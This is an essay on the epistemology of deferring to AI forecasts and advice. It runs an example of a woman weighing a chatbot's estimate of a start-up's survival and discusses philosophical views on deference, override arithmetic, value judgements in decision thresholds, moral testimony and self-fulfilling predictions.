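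Being better than the user is also a low standard. Keren imagines ignorant Al, who is very likely to be wrong about some question, and sophomore Sue, who is slightly less likely to be wrong. Al does better by copying Sue, but this hardly justifies him in believing what she says. If someone asked how he knew, he couldn't just reply that his own guesses are even worse. A chatbot could easily be like Sue on the subject of start-ups, slightly less likely than Marta to be wrong but still unreliable. Marta might still act on its figure if she has to choose and has nothing better to go on, but she shouldn't think she knows the odds.

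Finally, Raz assumes that no other relevant information is available, and this assumption often fails when people consult AI. The system usually draws on far more text about the general subject than the user has read, but the only information it has about her situation is what she has typed in or what it can find.

### Lange on deferring to AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange applies this debate to AI. He thinks some systems could be "artificial epistemic authorities", meaning that they are reliably better placed than their users to judge some subject. AI preemptionism is his name for the view that users should let such a system's output replace their own reasons. He sees the view's appeal, since a good system doesn't get tired and may lack some of the biases and conflicts of interest that human experts have. But he rejects it because he thinks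 AI strengthens three old objections to preemption.

The first is that it encourages uncritical deference. Any expert can overlook something that a layperson knows, and the layperson may notice this when the expert is human. An AI system with an impressive record and hidden workings can look infallible, and Lange worries that its users will assume it has already factored in their reasons. Marta could easily test that assumption, and it would often be false, because the system couldn't have factored in a rumour about the start-up that only she and two former employees have heard.

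His second objection is about entrenchment. Lackey had argued that Zagzebski's theory could make it rational for a woman brought up among white supremacists to defer to them, since she would judge their trustworthiness by the beliefs they had taught her. Lange thinks AI can create a similar trap that is harder to notice, because automated systems increasingly determine what people see and read. He adds that AI lacks the signs of failure people use to judge one another, such as hesitation and self-doubt.

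That last claim fits a program that labels X-rays better than it fits a chatbot, which will hedge at length if allowed to. Public scoring also offers a way out of the trap for some forecasts. For example, people can check whether a start-up went bankrupt, whatever its customers saw in their news feeds. But nobody scores most of the advice people get from chatbots about their lives, so the worry seems right there.

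The third objection is that people who defer lose their own grounds for belief. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, Jäger (2015) had already criticised a "Hobbesian approach" in Zagzebski's work, in which a person replaces all her previous reasons with the fact that the authority believes something. Lange points out that a human doctor shares a framework with her colleagues, so they can often reconstruct her reasoning. If a doctor sets aside her own reading of a scan in favour of an AI's unexplained verdict, she may have no reasoning to replace it with.

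Zagzebski's partial answer is that preempted reasons don't disappear. The doctor still remembers what she saw on the scan, just as the driver at the red light still knows that he is late. So she loses very little over one afternoon. Lange's objection is more convincing over a whole career, during which she might gradually stop forming her own view.

In place of preemption, Lange proposes a total evidence view. The AI's output should be a contributory reason, which the user combines with her own. In practice, she defers to a recognised authority by default but withholds or reconsiders her deference if any of four conditions holds:

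- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A human expert or another AI of comparable reliability disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The first condition on this list is met for Marta, because nobody has a record of her chatbot's two-year forecasts about start-ups. That gives her grounds for not deferring to its 70 per cent estimate. The chatbot may not even be an authority on the subject. Lange expects few current systems to qualify, and says the closest are narrow ones, such as medical imaging programs that have undergone rigorous clinical testing and let clinicians question odd results.

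The third condition could cause problems in practice. Someone who dislikes one chatbot's answer can ask several others in a minute, and if they are about equally good, one differing answer is enough to reopen the question. A user who seeks a second opinion only after bad news would follow Lange's rule but defeat its purpose.

### Is "defer unless" really different?

Lange presents his view as an alternative to preemption. But if none of the four conditions holds, his rule is that the user defers, so she ends up believing what the AI said, as a preemptionist would.

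The two views also allow many of the same exceptions. Grundmann says that an expert's judgement does not replace a layperson's own reasons if the layperson has cause to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert has gone outside the field, or that the evidence rationally permits more than one answer. The first exception is very close to Lange's fourth condition, and the second is very close to Lange's first.

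Suppose Marta learns from a friend at the start-up that last month's wages were late, and that late wages are three times as common among firms that will fail within two years as among firms that will survive. The AI's 70 per cent chance of survival is equivalent to odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying the second number by three to account for the news gives odds of 7 to 9, or about a 44 per cent chance of survival. Lange and Grundmann would both approve of this calculation if the AI had no information about the late wages. If the AI had that information and had already lowered its figure, both should tell her to keep the 70 per cent, because the new figure would count the late wages twice.

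They disagree more clearly about answers that seem absurd. Lackey, who also favours weighing all the evidence, asks what should happen if a trusted pastor says that women are morally inferior to men. If his testimony replaces everything his listener knows about men and women, she seems to have no grounds left for rejecting it. Zagzebski had already allowed in her book that an outrageous statement can make someone stop trusting an authority. Grundmann thinks this is cheating, because it gives weight to reasons that were supposed to have none. He would let people reject an expert's claim only for reasons from outside the expert's subject.

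He gives an example of why people shouldn't trust their sense of the absurd. If 12 metres were added to a rope that fits tightly around the equator, most people would expect the gap between the rope and the ground to be close to zero. It would be about 1.9 metres all the way round.

Lackey's side seems to have the better case when the source is an AI. Chatbots sometimes make mistakes that no competent human expert would make, such as inventing a court case, so an absurd answer is often a sign that something has gone wrong with the source. Someone who treats an absurd answer as a reason to check, rather than as proof of an error, can also accept the answer in the rope example.

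The remaining difference between Lange's view and preemption is mostly about attention. To notice that the AI has no information about the wages, Marta has to keep her own reasons in mind and compare them with what she told it. If she trusts it as an oracle, she will stop before making that comparison. A careful preemptionist would make it too, so both theories differ more from oracle-style trust than from each other. In *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, Grundmann insists that laypeople can take experts' authority seriously without exempting it from rational scrutiny.

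### When overriding pays

Both theories let users depart from the AI's answer when they have good reason to, so it matters how well users can recognise a good reason. For yes-or-no questions, overriding the AI improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where users override it.

Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and its user overrides it on 20 questions out of 100. The AI was wrong on 6 of those 20, or 30 per cent. The user corrects those 6 errors but turns 14 right answers into wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 90 to 82 per cent.

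This user isn't foolish. If she had picked the 20 questions at random, the AI would have been wrong on only 2 of them, so she is three times as good as chance at spotting its mistakes. It still isn't enough. If a is the AI's accuracy, s is the share of questions on which the user overrides it, and w is the share of those on which it was wrong, her final accuracy is

a + s(2w − 1)

and the second term is positive only if w is more than one half. Overriding pays only when the AI is wrong in most of the cases that the user picks.

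She also has to override fewer than 20 of the AI's 100 answers to improve the overall result. The AI makes only 10 errors, so if she overrode 20 answers, she would correct at most 10 and spoil at least 10. With an AI that is right 97 per cent of the time, she would have to override fewer than 6. As systems improve, users who want to improve on the AI's answers have to become much more selective, and they have fewer errors to learn from.

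A user can still outperform the AI if she knows where it is weak. An accuracy of 90 per cent is an average, and *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) makes the related point that people need more than general expertise to have authority on a particular question. Suppose the AI gets 78 out of 80 ordinary questions right, but only 12 out of 20 about companies that supply hospitals. Marta has paid those companies' invoices for years and gets 15 of the 20 right. If she leaves the 80 to the AI and answers the 20 herself, the total rises from 90 to 93. Assuming that their mistakes are unrelated, she will contradict the AI on 9 of the 20 and be right on 6 of those. A record of her own and the AI's results on that type of question is enough to make this choice, without a feeling about each answer.

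The reasoning so far counts every mistake as equally bad, but in decisions about what to do, some mistakes are often worse than others. If an AI says a hospital ward is not on fire, it may still be well worth evacuating 14 times for nothing to catch 6 fires. A cautious manager can do that while fully accepting the AI's estimate of the risk and disagreeing only about what to do.

### Broken legs

Psychologists found something similar long before modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed some twenty studies that compared professionals' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as how well people would do in training or whether they would break parole. The formulas did as well or better in almost all of the studies, even though the professionals could often use interviews and impressions as well.

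Meehl also described the best kind of exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would set the formula aside, because broken legs are too rare to have shown up in its data, and a human being can see at once that this one will probably keep him at home.

The broken leg fully meets Lange's fourth condition because it is easy to verify, is clearly missing from the formula, and almost settles the question by itself. Most reasons people have for overriding a prediction aren't like that. A manager's impression that a job applicant "seemed driven" may already be reflected in the applicant's results, and if it isn't, it might shift the odds a little. If the manager treats every such impression as a broken leg, she will soon be overriding 20 answers in 100. Marta's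 news about the late wages falls somewhere in between. It belongs in the calculation, but it doesn't settle whether the firm will survive.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

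In one experiment they discuss, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In another, which involved identifying birds in photographs, the AI alone scored 73 per cent and people alone 81, but together they reached 90. A plausible explanation is that people who know their birds can tell when the AI has got one wrong, while people who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one don't know which of the AI's answers to change.

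These experiments used older AI systems, so their average result gives little evidence of what people can achieve with the systems of 2026. The pattern in the results is more worrying, because AI now outperforms people on many more tasks. If the pattern holds, the people who most want to correct a good forecasting system will usually be the ones who shouldn't. The ForecastBench and Metaculus contests can't settle this, since they compare people with machines. A better test would have skilled forecasters revise a leading system's answers and then score both versions.

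The evidence supports preemption, at least for yes-or-no questions on which the AI has a clear, measured advantage. It doesn't support preemption where the person is the better judge, or where nobody has measured how accurate either of them is. The poor results in these experiments show that people weighed the evidence badly, not that weighing it is irrational. If Marta's information is new and she gives it the right weight, she can improve on the forecast of a much better forecaster.

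### Can a machine be an authority?

Some philosophers object that an AI system can't be an authority at all. Whether it can depends largely on what an authority has to be. Some theories require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons, while others require only that it be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Rico Hauswald discusses machines as candidates in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), and Lange draws on his work to argue that some AI systems qualify under the second kind of theory. Lange also argues that since AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, we have a reason to reject theories that require beliefs.

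People can treat something as an authority when it isn't one, as the history of oracles shows. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions are. They therefore reject the idea that high accuracy alone could oblige people to rely on a system. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that if large language models can't take responsibility or be held accountable, they can't be epistemic authorities.

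Both objections identify something that a good human expert has and a chatbot may lack. A doctor who understands an illness can say what would change her mind, and if she was careless, her patient can demand an explanation. Zagzebski herself accepts that the relationship between people makes an authority stronger than a navigation system could be. But drivers can sensibly follow a navigation system that doesn't understand Paris and can't be held to account for a wrong turn. When the aim is only to reach an accurate belief, the source needs to be reliable on the question at hand, and the user needs good evidence that it is. The track-record argument therefore still applies to machines even if we keep the word "authority" for people.

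That leaves opacity, the difficulty of seeing why a system gave the answer it did. Lange cites Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma's *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) for the view that trust in AI depends on reliability and doesn't necessarily require transparency. This must be right in one respect, because people took effective medicines long before anyone could explain how they worked, and a patient who insisted on an explanation first would have been worse off.

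But a track record can replace an explanation only for cases like the ones in the record. When a case may be different, the user needs to know what the system took into account. Marta can't tell whether to lower the 70 per cent because of the late wages unless she knows whether the figure already includes them, and she can't learn that from the number alone. The doctor with the scan has the same problem if she knows that an old injury can look like a tumour but can't find out whether the system has allowed for it. Opacity makes broken-leg cases harder to recognise, even when the system is extremely accurate on average.

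A chatbot is less opaque than a bare number in that Marta can ask it for reasons. Those may not be the reasons that produced the answer, since a model can write a convincing justification for a figure it arrived at in some other way. She can learn more by opening a new conversation, giving the same details, adding that the wages were late, and seeing whether the figure changes. If it drops sharply, the first answer probably didn't take the late wages into account. If it stays at 70 per cent, the chatbot either treats late wages as no cause for concern or wasn't using her details much.

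## Why does a good forecast not settle what to do?

Even if the 70 per cent were the best possible forecast of the start-up's survival, Marta would still have to decide whether to resign. For that she needs to know what would happen if she left, what would happen if she stayed, and how much she would mind each result.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. A commuter who sees clouds has to decide whether to take an umbrella, and a policymaker in a drought has to decide whether to pay for a rain dance. The commuter needs only a forecast, because umbrellas don't affect the weather. The policymaker needs to know whether the dance would cause rain that wouldn't otherwise fall.

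They put the difference in a formula. If X is the choice, Y is the outcome that matters (here, rain) and π is how well things go for the person choosing, then the effect of the choice is

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The term ∂π/∂X is the value of the choice if it doesn't change the weather. An umbrella is useful in rain and a nuisance in sunshine, so working out this term requires a forecast. The rest of the formula multiplies how much the weather matters by how much the choice changes it, which requires knowledge of causes. The umbrella decision needs only the first part because umbrellas don't affect the weather. The rain dance decision needs only the second because a rain dance could help only by bringing rain.

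Some real decisions are similar to deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Kleinberg and colleagues studied hip and knee replacements among Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Recovery is painful and takes months, so the operation does little for someone who dies within the year. About 4 per cent of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 24 per cent did. They estimated that giving those operations to lower-risk patients instead would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year, but would also postpone surgery for about 38,500 people who would have survived the year.

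That means nearly four people are kept waiting for each futile operation avoided. This might well be worth it, since other patients in pain would get the operations, but a better forecast of who will die can't settle whether it is. Using the formula requires already knowing how much each result matters, which is a lot to assume when the results affect other people.

Most choices need both parts of the formula, in practice a forecast for each option. Marta's chatbot gave her a figure for the start-up but none for the hospital. If the hospital is likely to outsource its accounting next year, staying is risky too, and the start-up may be the safer job.

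It is often hard to forecast the outcome of each option. A judge who refuses bail, for example, never learns what the defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that an algorithm's predictions could help courts reduce every category of crime. But they concluded that such gains depend on defining the courts' goals clearly and properly estimating what would have happened under other decisions.

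A forecast of a patient's risk doesn't settle whether to prescribe a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) discusses American guidelines that recommend statins when a calculator puts a patient's risk of heart attack or stroke above a cutoff such as 10 per cent. The calculator estimates how often these illnesses occur in people who share the patient's age, blood pressure and other characteristics. It doesn't estimate how much the drug would change this patient's risk, which may vary with age. Patients with the same risk may also differ in how much they would mind side effects such as muscle pain.

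### When a precaution is worth its cost

Simple precautions show exactly where values enter a decision. Suppose that a precaution costs C and completely prevents a loss L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Anyone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Anyone who doesn't has an expected loss of p × L. The precaution is therefore worthwhile if C is less than p × L, which means

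p > C/L

Two neighbours hear that there is a 30 per cent chance of a flood, and each could buy sandbags that cost 2. One has just carpeted her cellar and would lose 10 in a flood without them, so she should buy them if the chance of a flood is above 20 per cent. The other keeps old furniture in his cellar and would lose 5, so he should buy them only if the chance is above 40 per cent. At 30 per cent, only she should buy the sandbags, even if they both accept the forecast.

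Few precautions work perfectly. If sandbags only reduce the chance of flooding from p to q, they are worthwhile when

(p − q) × L > C

If the sandbags halve the risk, the woman with the carpet should buy them only if the chance of a flood is above 40 per cent, so at 30 per cent she should now save her money. A useless precaution leaves p and q equal, so no forecast of drought, however alarming, can justify paying for a rain dance that doesn't work.

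The same arithmetic shows the assumption behind the cutoff for statins. If a statin lowered everyone's risk of a heart attack or stroke by a quarter, a patient with a 10 per cent risk would see it fall by 2.5 percentage points. Recommending the drug to every such patient assumes that taking it for years is less than a fortieth as bad as a heart attack or stroke. Plenty of patients would agree, but someone whose legs ached every day from the drug might not.

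### What a bare recommendation hides

If the man with the old furniture asks an AI whether to buy sandbags and it answers "Yes", he can't see what threshold it used. It may have assumed he has a carpet. If he thinks the answer is wrong, he can't tell whether he disagrees about the weather or about the value of what's in his cellar.

He could ask what it assumed, but its answer may be unreliable. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave medical cases to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two settings. They asked each model how likely the patient was to have a disease and, separately, whether it would call the patient ill, call the patient not ill, or defer to someone else. They then worked out which weights on a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral best explained its decisions. For example, a model that treats a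 missed illness as nine times as bad as a false alarm, and can't defer, should call a patient ill whenever the probability is above 10 per cent.

The error penalties that the researchers inferred in this way matched 61 to 82 per cent of each model's decisions. The penalties that the models gave when asked matched only 24 to 58 per cent. These stated penalties tended to exaggerate how much more a missed illness counted than a false alarm in the models' decisions.

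Telling a model how bad to consider each outcome helped, but not reliably. Its decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. Even at its high-reasoning setting, GPT-5 moved the wrong way in one case in eight. Adding a probability to the question also made the models less likely to defer, although a probability doesn't indicate how bad deferring is.

These models are no longer the newest, and later ones may describe themselves better. The method also assumes that models act on the probabilities they state. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) had tested this assumption on the same medical problems, and the wording that Yamin and colleagues used did well.

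The weights a model implicitly gives to different bad outcomes may not reflect anyone's considered view. Chatbots learn partly by imitating what people write, and Weisenthal points out that imitation works the same way whether or not the people imitated were getting good results. He imagines a community where doctors prescribe statins by looking only at cholesterol. A system that copied them would do the same, whether or not this prevented heart attacks.

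### Belt buckles and monkeys

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether experts can keep values out of their answers. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of some ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before they tested the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

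Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew a different conclusion from the same reasoning. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses. In his example, tests make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The same evidence could be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who declares the vaccine safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. If she reports only the probability, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether to use it.

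Jeffrey calculates what a skater should do if she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the ice on a lake will hold. If a soaking would be as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good, she should try the ice. By the same calculation, she should stay off it if a soaking would be more than four times as bad as the skating would be good. Her choice therefore also depends on how much she would mind a soaking, which the person who measured the ice does not need to know.

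Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95 per cent, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept this hypothesis or any other. His answer is consistent, but it makes it hard to say what a scientist is doing when she writes the number down, and Jeffrey admitted that Rudner's objection was weighty.

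An example from Dina Babushkina's *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe* helps illustrate Rudner's point. You will adopt an animal if it is a dog, but you can't see it. An AI system with an impressive success rate analyzes a photograph and gives you a percentage for "dog". You don't know that all the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow, or that it identifies wolves by the snow. Babushkina argues that people who decide with the help of such systems have a duty to examine their reasons for believing the output. How carefully you should examine them surely depends on the consequences of being wrong, and bringing home a wolf is worse than turning away a dog.

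Other philosophers have developed the same objection to Jeffrey. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, quotes Daniel Steel's argument that probabilities depend on accepting data, background knowledge and a statistical model, and that accepting any of these could be a harmful mistake. Karaca applies this to programs that sort cases into two groups, such as cancer and no cancer. Their developers have to decide how heavily to penalise each kind of error during training, so they judge how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm before any doctor uses the program. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, thinks some arguments of this kind are too hasty, because developers also have purely scientific reasons for their designs, but he accepts that non-scientific values inevitably enter when developers put those designs into practice.

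### What should the AI give its user?

If AI developers followed Jeffrey's advice, a chatbot would give Marta the 70 per cent figure and leave the decision to her. A supplier deciding whether to give the start-up credit could use the same figure, and so could an investor who has put small sums into fifty similar firms. No single recommendation would suit all three, because a 70 per cent chance may be very good for the investor but too low for Marta, who has only one career.

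Rudner's objection still applies to the probability. Somebody has to decide whether a start-up counts as "still trading" after a rival buys it and closes its office, and how long the system should search for bad news before it answers. Public scoring limits the damage these choices can do. If a developer kept lowering its forecasts to be safe, people could see its calibration suffer. Scoring forecasts does not reveal the threshold behind a "yes", and a bare recommendation can contain many more of the developer's values than a probability may.

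However, probabilities alone aren't always enough. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise governments have to make value judgements for practical reasons. Real World Data Science's *Beyond Quantification* (2025) describes a proposal that AI systems for professionals should also signal when a question calls for ethical judgement. Marta asked what to do, and if she doesn't know how to get from 70 per cent to a decision, she may do what she already felt like doing.

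A better reply would forecast both options and include what the advice depends on. For example, the offer might look reasonable if she could manage six months without pay, but too risky if she couldn't. This would help her decide, and she can judge whether she could manage that long better than any chatbot can.

Sometimes a bare verdict is fine. A smoke alarm goes off without giving a probability of fire. Burnt toast can trigger it, and people put up with this because almost everyone would rather have many false alarms than sleep through one fire. When people's thresholds are that similar, an engineer can choose one for them all, but people's thresholds for leaving a job or a marriage vary much more.

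### Asking a machine what is right

In the examples so far, the user supplies the values, but people also ask AI what their values should be or what morality requires. Suppose Marta's colleagues once covered for her during a family illness, and the hospital's annual audit starts in three weeks. She asks the chatbot whether it would be wrong to leave them now. If she accepts its answer without seeing why it is right, she is deferring to it on a moral question.

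Many philosophers find it stranger to defer to others about morality than about the weather. *A plea for moral deference* notes that they have called moral deference "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy". Alison Hills tries to explain what is wrong with it in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

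Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. Hills regards moral understanding as a set of abilities, such as following and giving moral explanations and drawing moral conclusions for oneself. Without these abilities, Eleanor would have to ask her friend again to find out whether eating oysters is wrong. Her action may also have less moral worth. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* explains that Hills and Sarah McGrath both think deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. Eleanor gives up bacon because of what her friend said, not for any reason to do with pigs.

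Even if understanding matters, deferring to someone else may not be a mistake. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that another person's word can give us at most knowledge, not understanding, but points out that this makes relying on it less than ideal rather than bad. Eleanor wouldn't understand the ethics of eating meat any better if she ignored her friend and ordered a steak.

David Enoch goes further in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), arguing that people sometimes ought to defer because it lowers the risk of doing wrong. Marta might misjudge what she owes other people three times in ten and know an adviser who does so only once in ten. If she relies on her own judgement so that her action will have more moral worth, her colleagues bear the extra risk. They could reasonably complain that her moral development did not justify ruining an audit.

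That seems right when Marta has to act and can't see the answer for herself. When she has time, she can ask the adviser for reasons and think them over, which Hills would encourage. Their real disagreement is about cases where the reasons don't convince her, even though the adviser has a better record than she does.

It is hard to know whether an AI adviser has a better record on moral questions. A start-up's bankruptcy can show that a forecaster was overconfident, but no event shows that Marta was wrong to leave before the audit. Enoch's argument requires some evidence that the adviser is reliable, and people who defer to a chatbot on moral questions rarely have much.

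Nikolaj Møller, in Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* (2022), discusses Robert Sparrow's argument that machines can't provide the right kind of evidence. According to Sparrow, we should follow moral advice only from someone with moral authority, which takes wisdom, compassion and trustworthiness. We recognise these qualities through a person's face, body and voice, which machines lack.

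Møller answers that readers often recognise wisdom in authors they have never seen. He also thinks an adviser with good judgement doesn't need authority. He imagines Henry, a shy man with a stutter who is an excellent judge of Christian morality. Most of his community don't know this, but his family do, and they sensibly take his advice. The credentials Møller would look for in any moral adviser, human or artificial, are relevant moral experience and freedom from influences that distort judgement, such as racial bias.

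Møller is right that a face isn't necessary, but the credentials he proposes are difficult to apply to a chatbot. It has learned from descriptions of many dilemmas but has never had to live with the result of one. Its biases may also be harder to spot than a friend's. Henry's case is easier than most because his family already share the standards he judges by. An AI could earn trust in a similar way by helping people keep commitments they already have, since they could check its advice against those commitments.

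In Møller's main example, Ann and Greg want a child but worry about the environment, so they ask an app, which advises them not to have one. An app might be very good at estimating the emissions, but how much those should count against having a child is a different sort of question. Møller also doubts that people would follow an app's advice on such a choice, even if it were reasonable to do so.

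### Predicting your own decision

An AI with enough information about Marta might even forecast what she will decide. Suppose it has read months of messages about how tired she is of the hospital, and puts the chance that she will resign at 80 per cent. Her manager could reasonably start looking for a replacement. Marta can't use the figure that way, because she is still deciding whether to resign, and the fact that she probably will isn't a reason to do it.

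Jean-Paul Sartre describes a similar situation in *Being and Nothingness* (1943). A gambler has sincerely resolved to stop, but when he approaches the gaming table the next day, he finds that his resolution doesn't hold him back. It is now a fact about his past, and he has to decide again whether to gamble.

Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), uses the example to show that people can think about themselves in two ways. The gambler can treat his resolution as evidence, as an observer would, and conclude that he will probably keep it because he usually keeps his resolutions. But he also has to act, and he can't wait to find out whether the resolution will hold, since it will hold only if he sticks to it. To do that, he has to go back to his reasons for stopping, such as the money his family needs. If he relies on the forecast instead, he is treating his own decision as something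 that will happen to him.

Forecasts about oneself can still be useful. A gambler who knows that he gives in nine nights out of ten would be wise to walk home by another street and leave his bank card with his brother. Those precautions help him carry out a decision not to gamble. If he sits down at the table because he was going to give in anyway, he is using the forecast as an excuse for not deciding.

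Promises make this harder, as Berislav Marušić argues in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). Suppose the start-up asks Marta to promise to stay for two years, and a chatbot correctly tells her that only 35 per cent of people in such jobs stay that long. Her promise seems insincere if she believes she will probably leave, but she seems to be ignoring the evidence if she believes she will stay.

Marušić argues that if staying is up to Marta, she can settle whether she will stay by deciding to, instead of answering the question as an observer would. She can base her belief that she will stay on her reasons for staying. Her new employer can't settle the question that way and has to choose between trusting her and relying on the odds.

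Most of the people who left early probably meant to stay too, so Marta needs some reason to think she will manage what they didn't. Without one, her belief looks like wishful thinking. The 35 per cent is at least good evidence that staying is difficult, so she should find out why the others left before she promises anything. Some may have left because the firm ran out of money or a parent fell ill. Those things aren't up to her, and her resolve is no reason to ignore how likely they are. She could instead promise only not to look for another job for two years, since that is something she can decide.

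### Choices that change the chooser

The sandbag calculation works because both neighbours know how much they would mind a flood. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't know this in some of life's biggest choices. Someone who has never had a child can't know what having one will be like for her, so she has no proper basis for putting a value on it. Having the child may also change what she cares about, so that she later judges the decision by different standards from the ones she used to make it.

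Paul gives the example of an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted, and they tell you that it is wonderful and that you can't understand it while you are human. You have no reason to think they are lying, but perhaps becoming a vampire makes people enjoy being one.

More accurate forecasts of events wouldn't solve this problem. An AI could correctly predict how much Ann and Greg would sleep, earn and argue after having a baby, and they still wouldn't know what it would be like to love that child. Paul suggests that people in their position ask instead whether they want to discover what that life is like and who they would become.

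Her critics reply that people can have evidence about how good an experience will be without being able to imagine it. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa defend this view in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015). Other people's experiences seem to be useful evidence in small matters. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a speed date. The women predicted more accurately when they knew how much another woman had enjoyed meeting the same man than when they had seen his photograph and profile.

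An AI system might extend this method by finding thousands of parents who were once much like Ann and Greg. Ann and Greg would be foolish to ignore what those parents said. But people who look alike in the data can live very differently, as the Fragile Families Challenge showed.

A good forecast also leaves the vampire problem unsolved. Suppose 90 per cent of parents who used to share Ann's worries about the planet are glad they had children, partly because they now worry less about it. This is good evidence that Ann would be glad too. She still has to decide whether that future contentment should count for more than the convictions she has today, and a larger survey wouldn't help her decide.

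## What if acting on the forecast changes the outcome?

A forecast about people, unlike a weather forecast, can change the outcome it predicts when they act on it. Computer scientists call this performative prediction. For example, if a newspaper reports that Marta's start-up will probably fail, customers may leave and suppliers may demand cash in advance, which could cause it to fail.

### The bank and the ballot

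The sociologist Robert K. Merton described the best-known kind in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a healthy bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank can't pay its depositors, so they all rush to withdraw their savings, and then it can't pay them. The rumour was false at first, but whoever started it can now cite the bank's failure as proof.

Merton also noted the opposite, a self-defeating prophecy, which fails because people react to it. Before the battle of Salamis, interpreters predicted that the Athenians would lose there and told them to leave Attica. If the Athenians had obeyed, they would not have fought the battle, and the predicted defeat would not have happened.

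Two papers from 1954 proved that a published forecast about people can be correct without relying on luck, even when people react to it. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, was mainly about prices, and *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, by Herbert Simon, was about elections.

Suppose a pollster announces that a candidate will get a certain share of the vote. Some voters like to back a winner and others feel sorry for a loser, so the announcement affects the result. If he announces 0 per cent, she can't get less than that, and if he announces 100 per cent, she can't get more. So as the announced share rises from 0 to 100, her actual share starts at or above it and ends at or below it. If her actual share changes without jumps, the two must be equal at some figure, and a pollster who announces that figure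 will be right.

To find the figure, he has to know how voters will react to every possible announcement, which is hard to predict. The proof also doesn't show whether publishing the correct forecast would do any good.

### A shortage that didn't have to happen

Suppose, in an invented example, that a town has a 10 per cent chance of running out of petrol next week if the official forecast puts the risk at zero. Drivers fill spare cans when they read a warning, and the higher the published risk p, the more they hoard. The true risk is

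0.1 + 0.8p

An accurate forecast has to equal the risk that results from publishing it, so p = 0.1 + 0.8p, and the only accurate forecast is 50 per cent. An official who publishes 10 per cent will face a true risk of 18 per cent. If she publishes 50 per cent every week for a hundred weeks, the town will run out about fifty times and her forecasts will be perfectly calibrated. About forty of those shortages wouldn't have happened if she had published zero.

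In another town, the petrol companies respond to warnings by sending extra tankers, and the true risk is 0.9 − 0.8p. The only accurate forecast is again 50 per cent, but here publishing it has cut the risk from 90 per cent. The two officials would have identical records for accuracy, so accuracy doesn't show whether a forecast did harm or good. To find out, somebody has to work out what would have happened without it.

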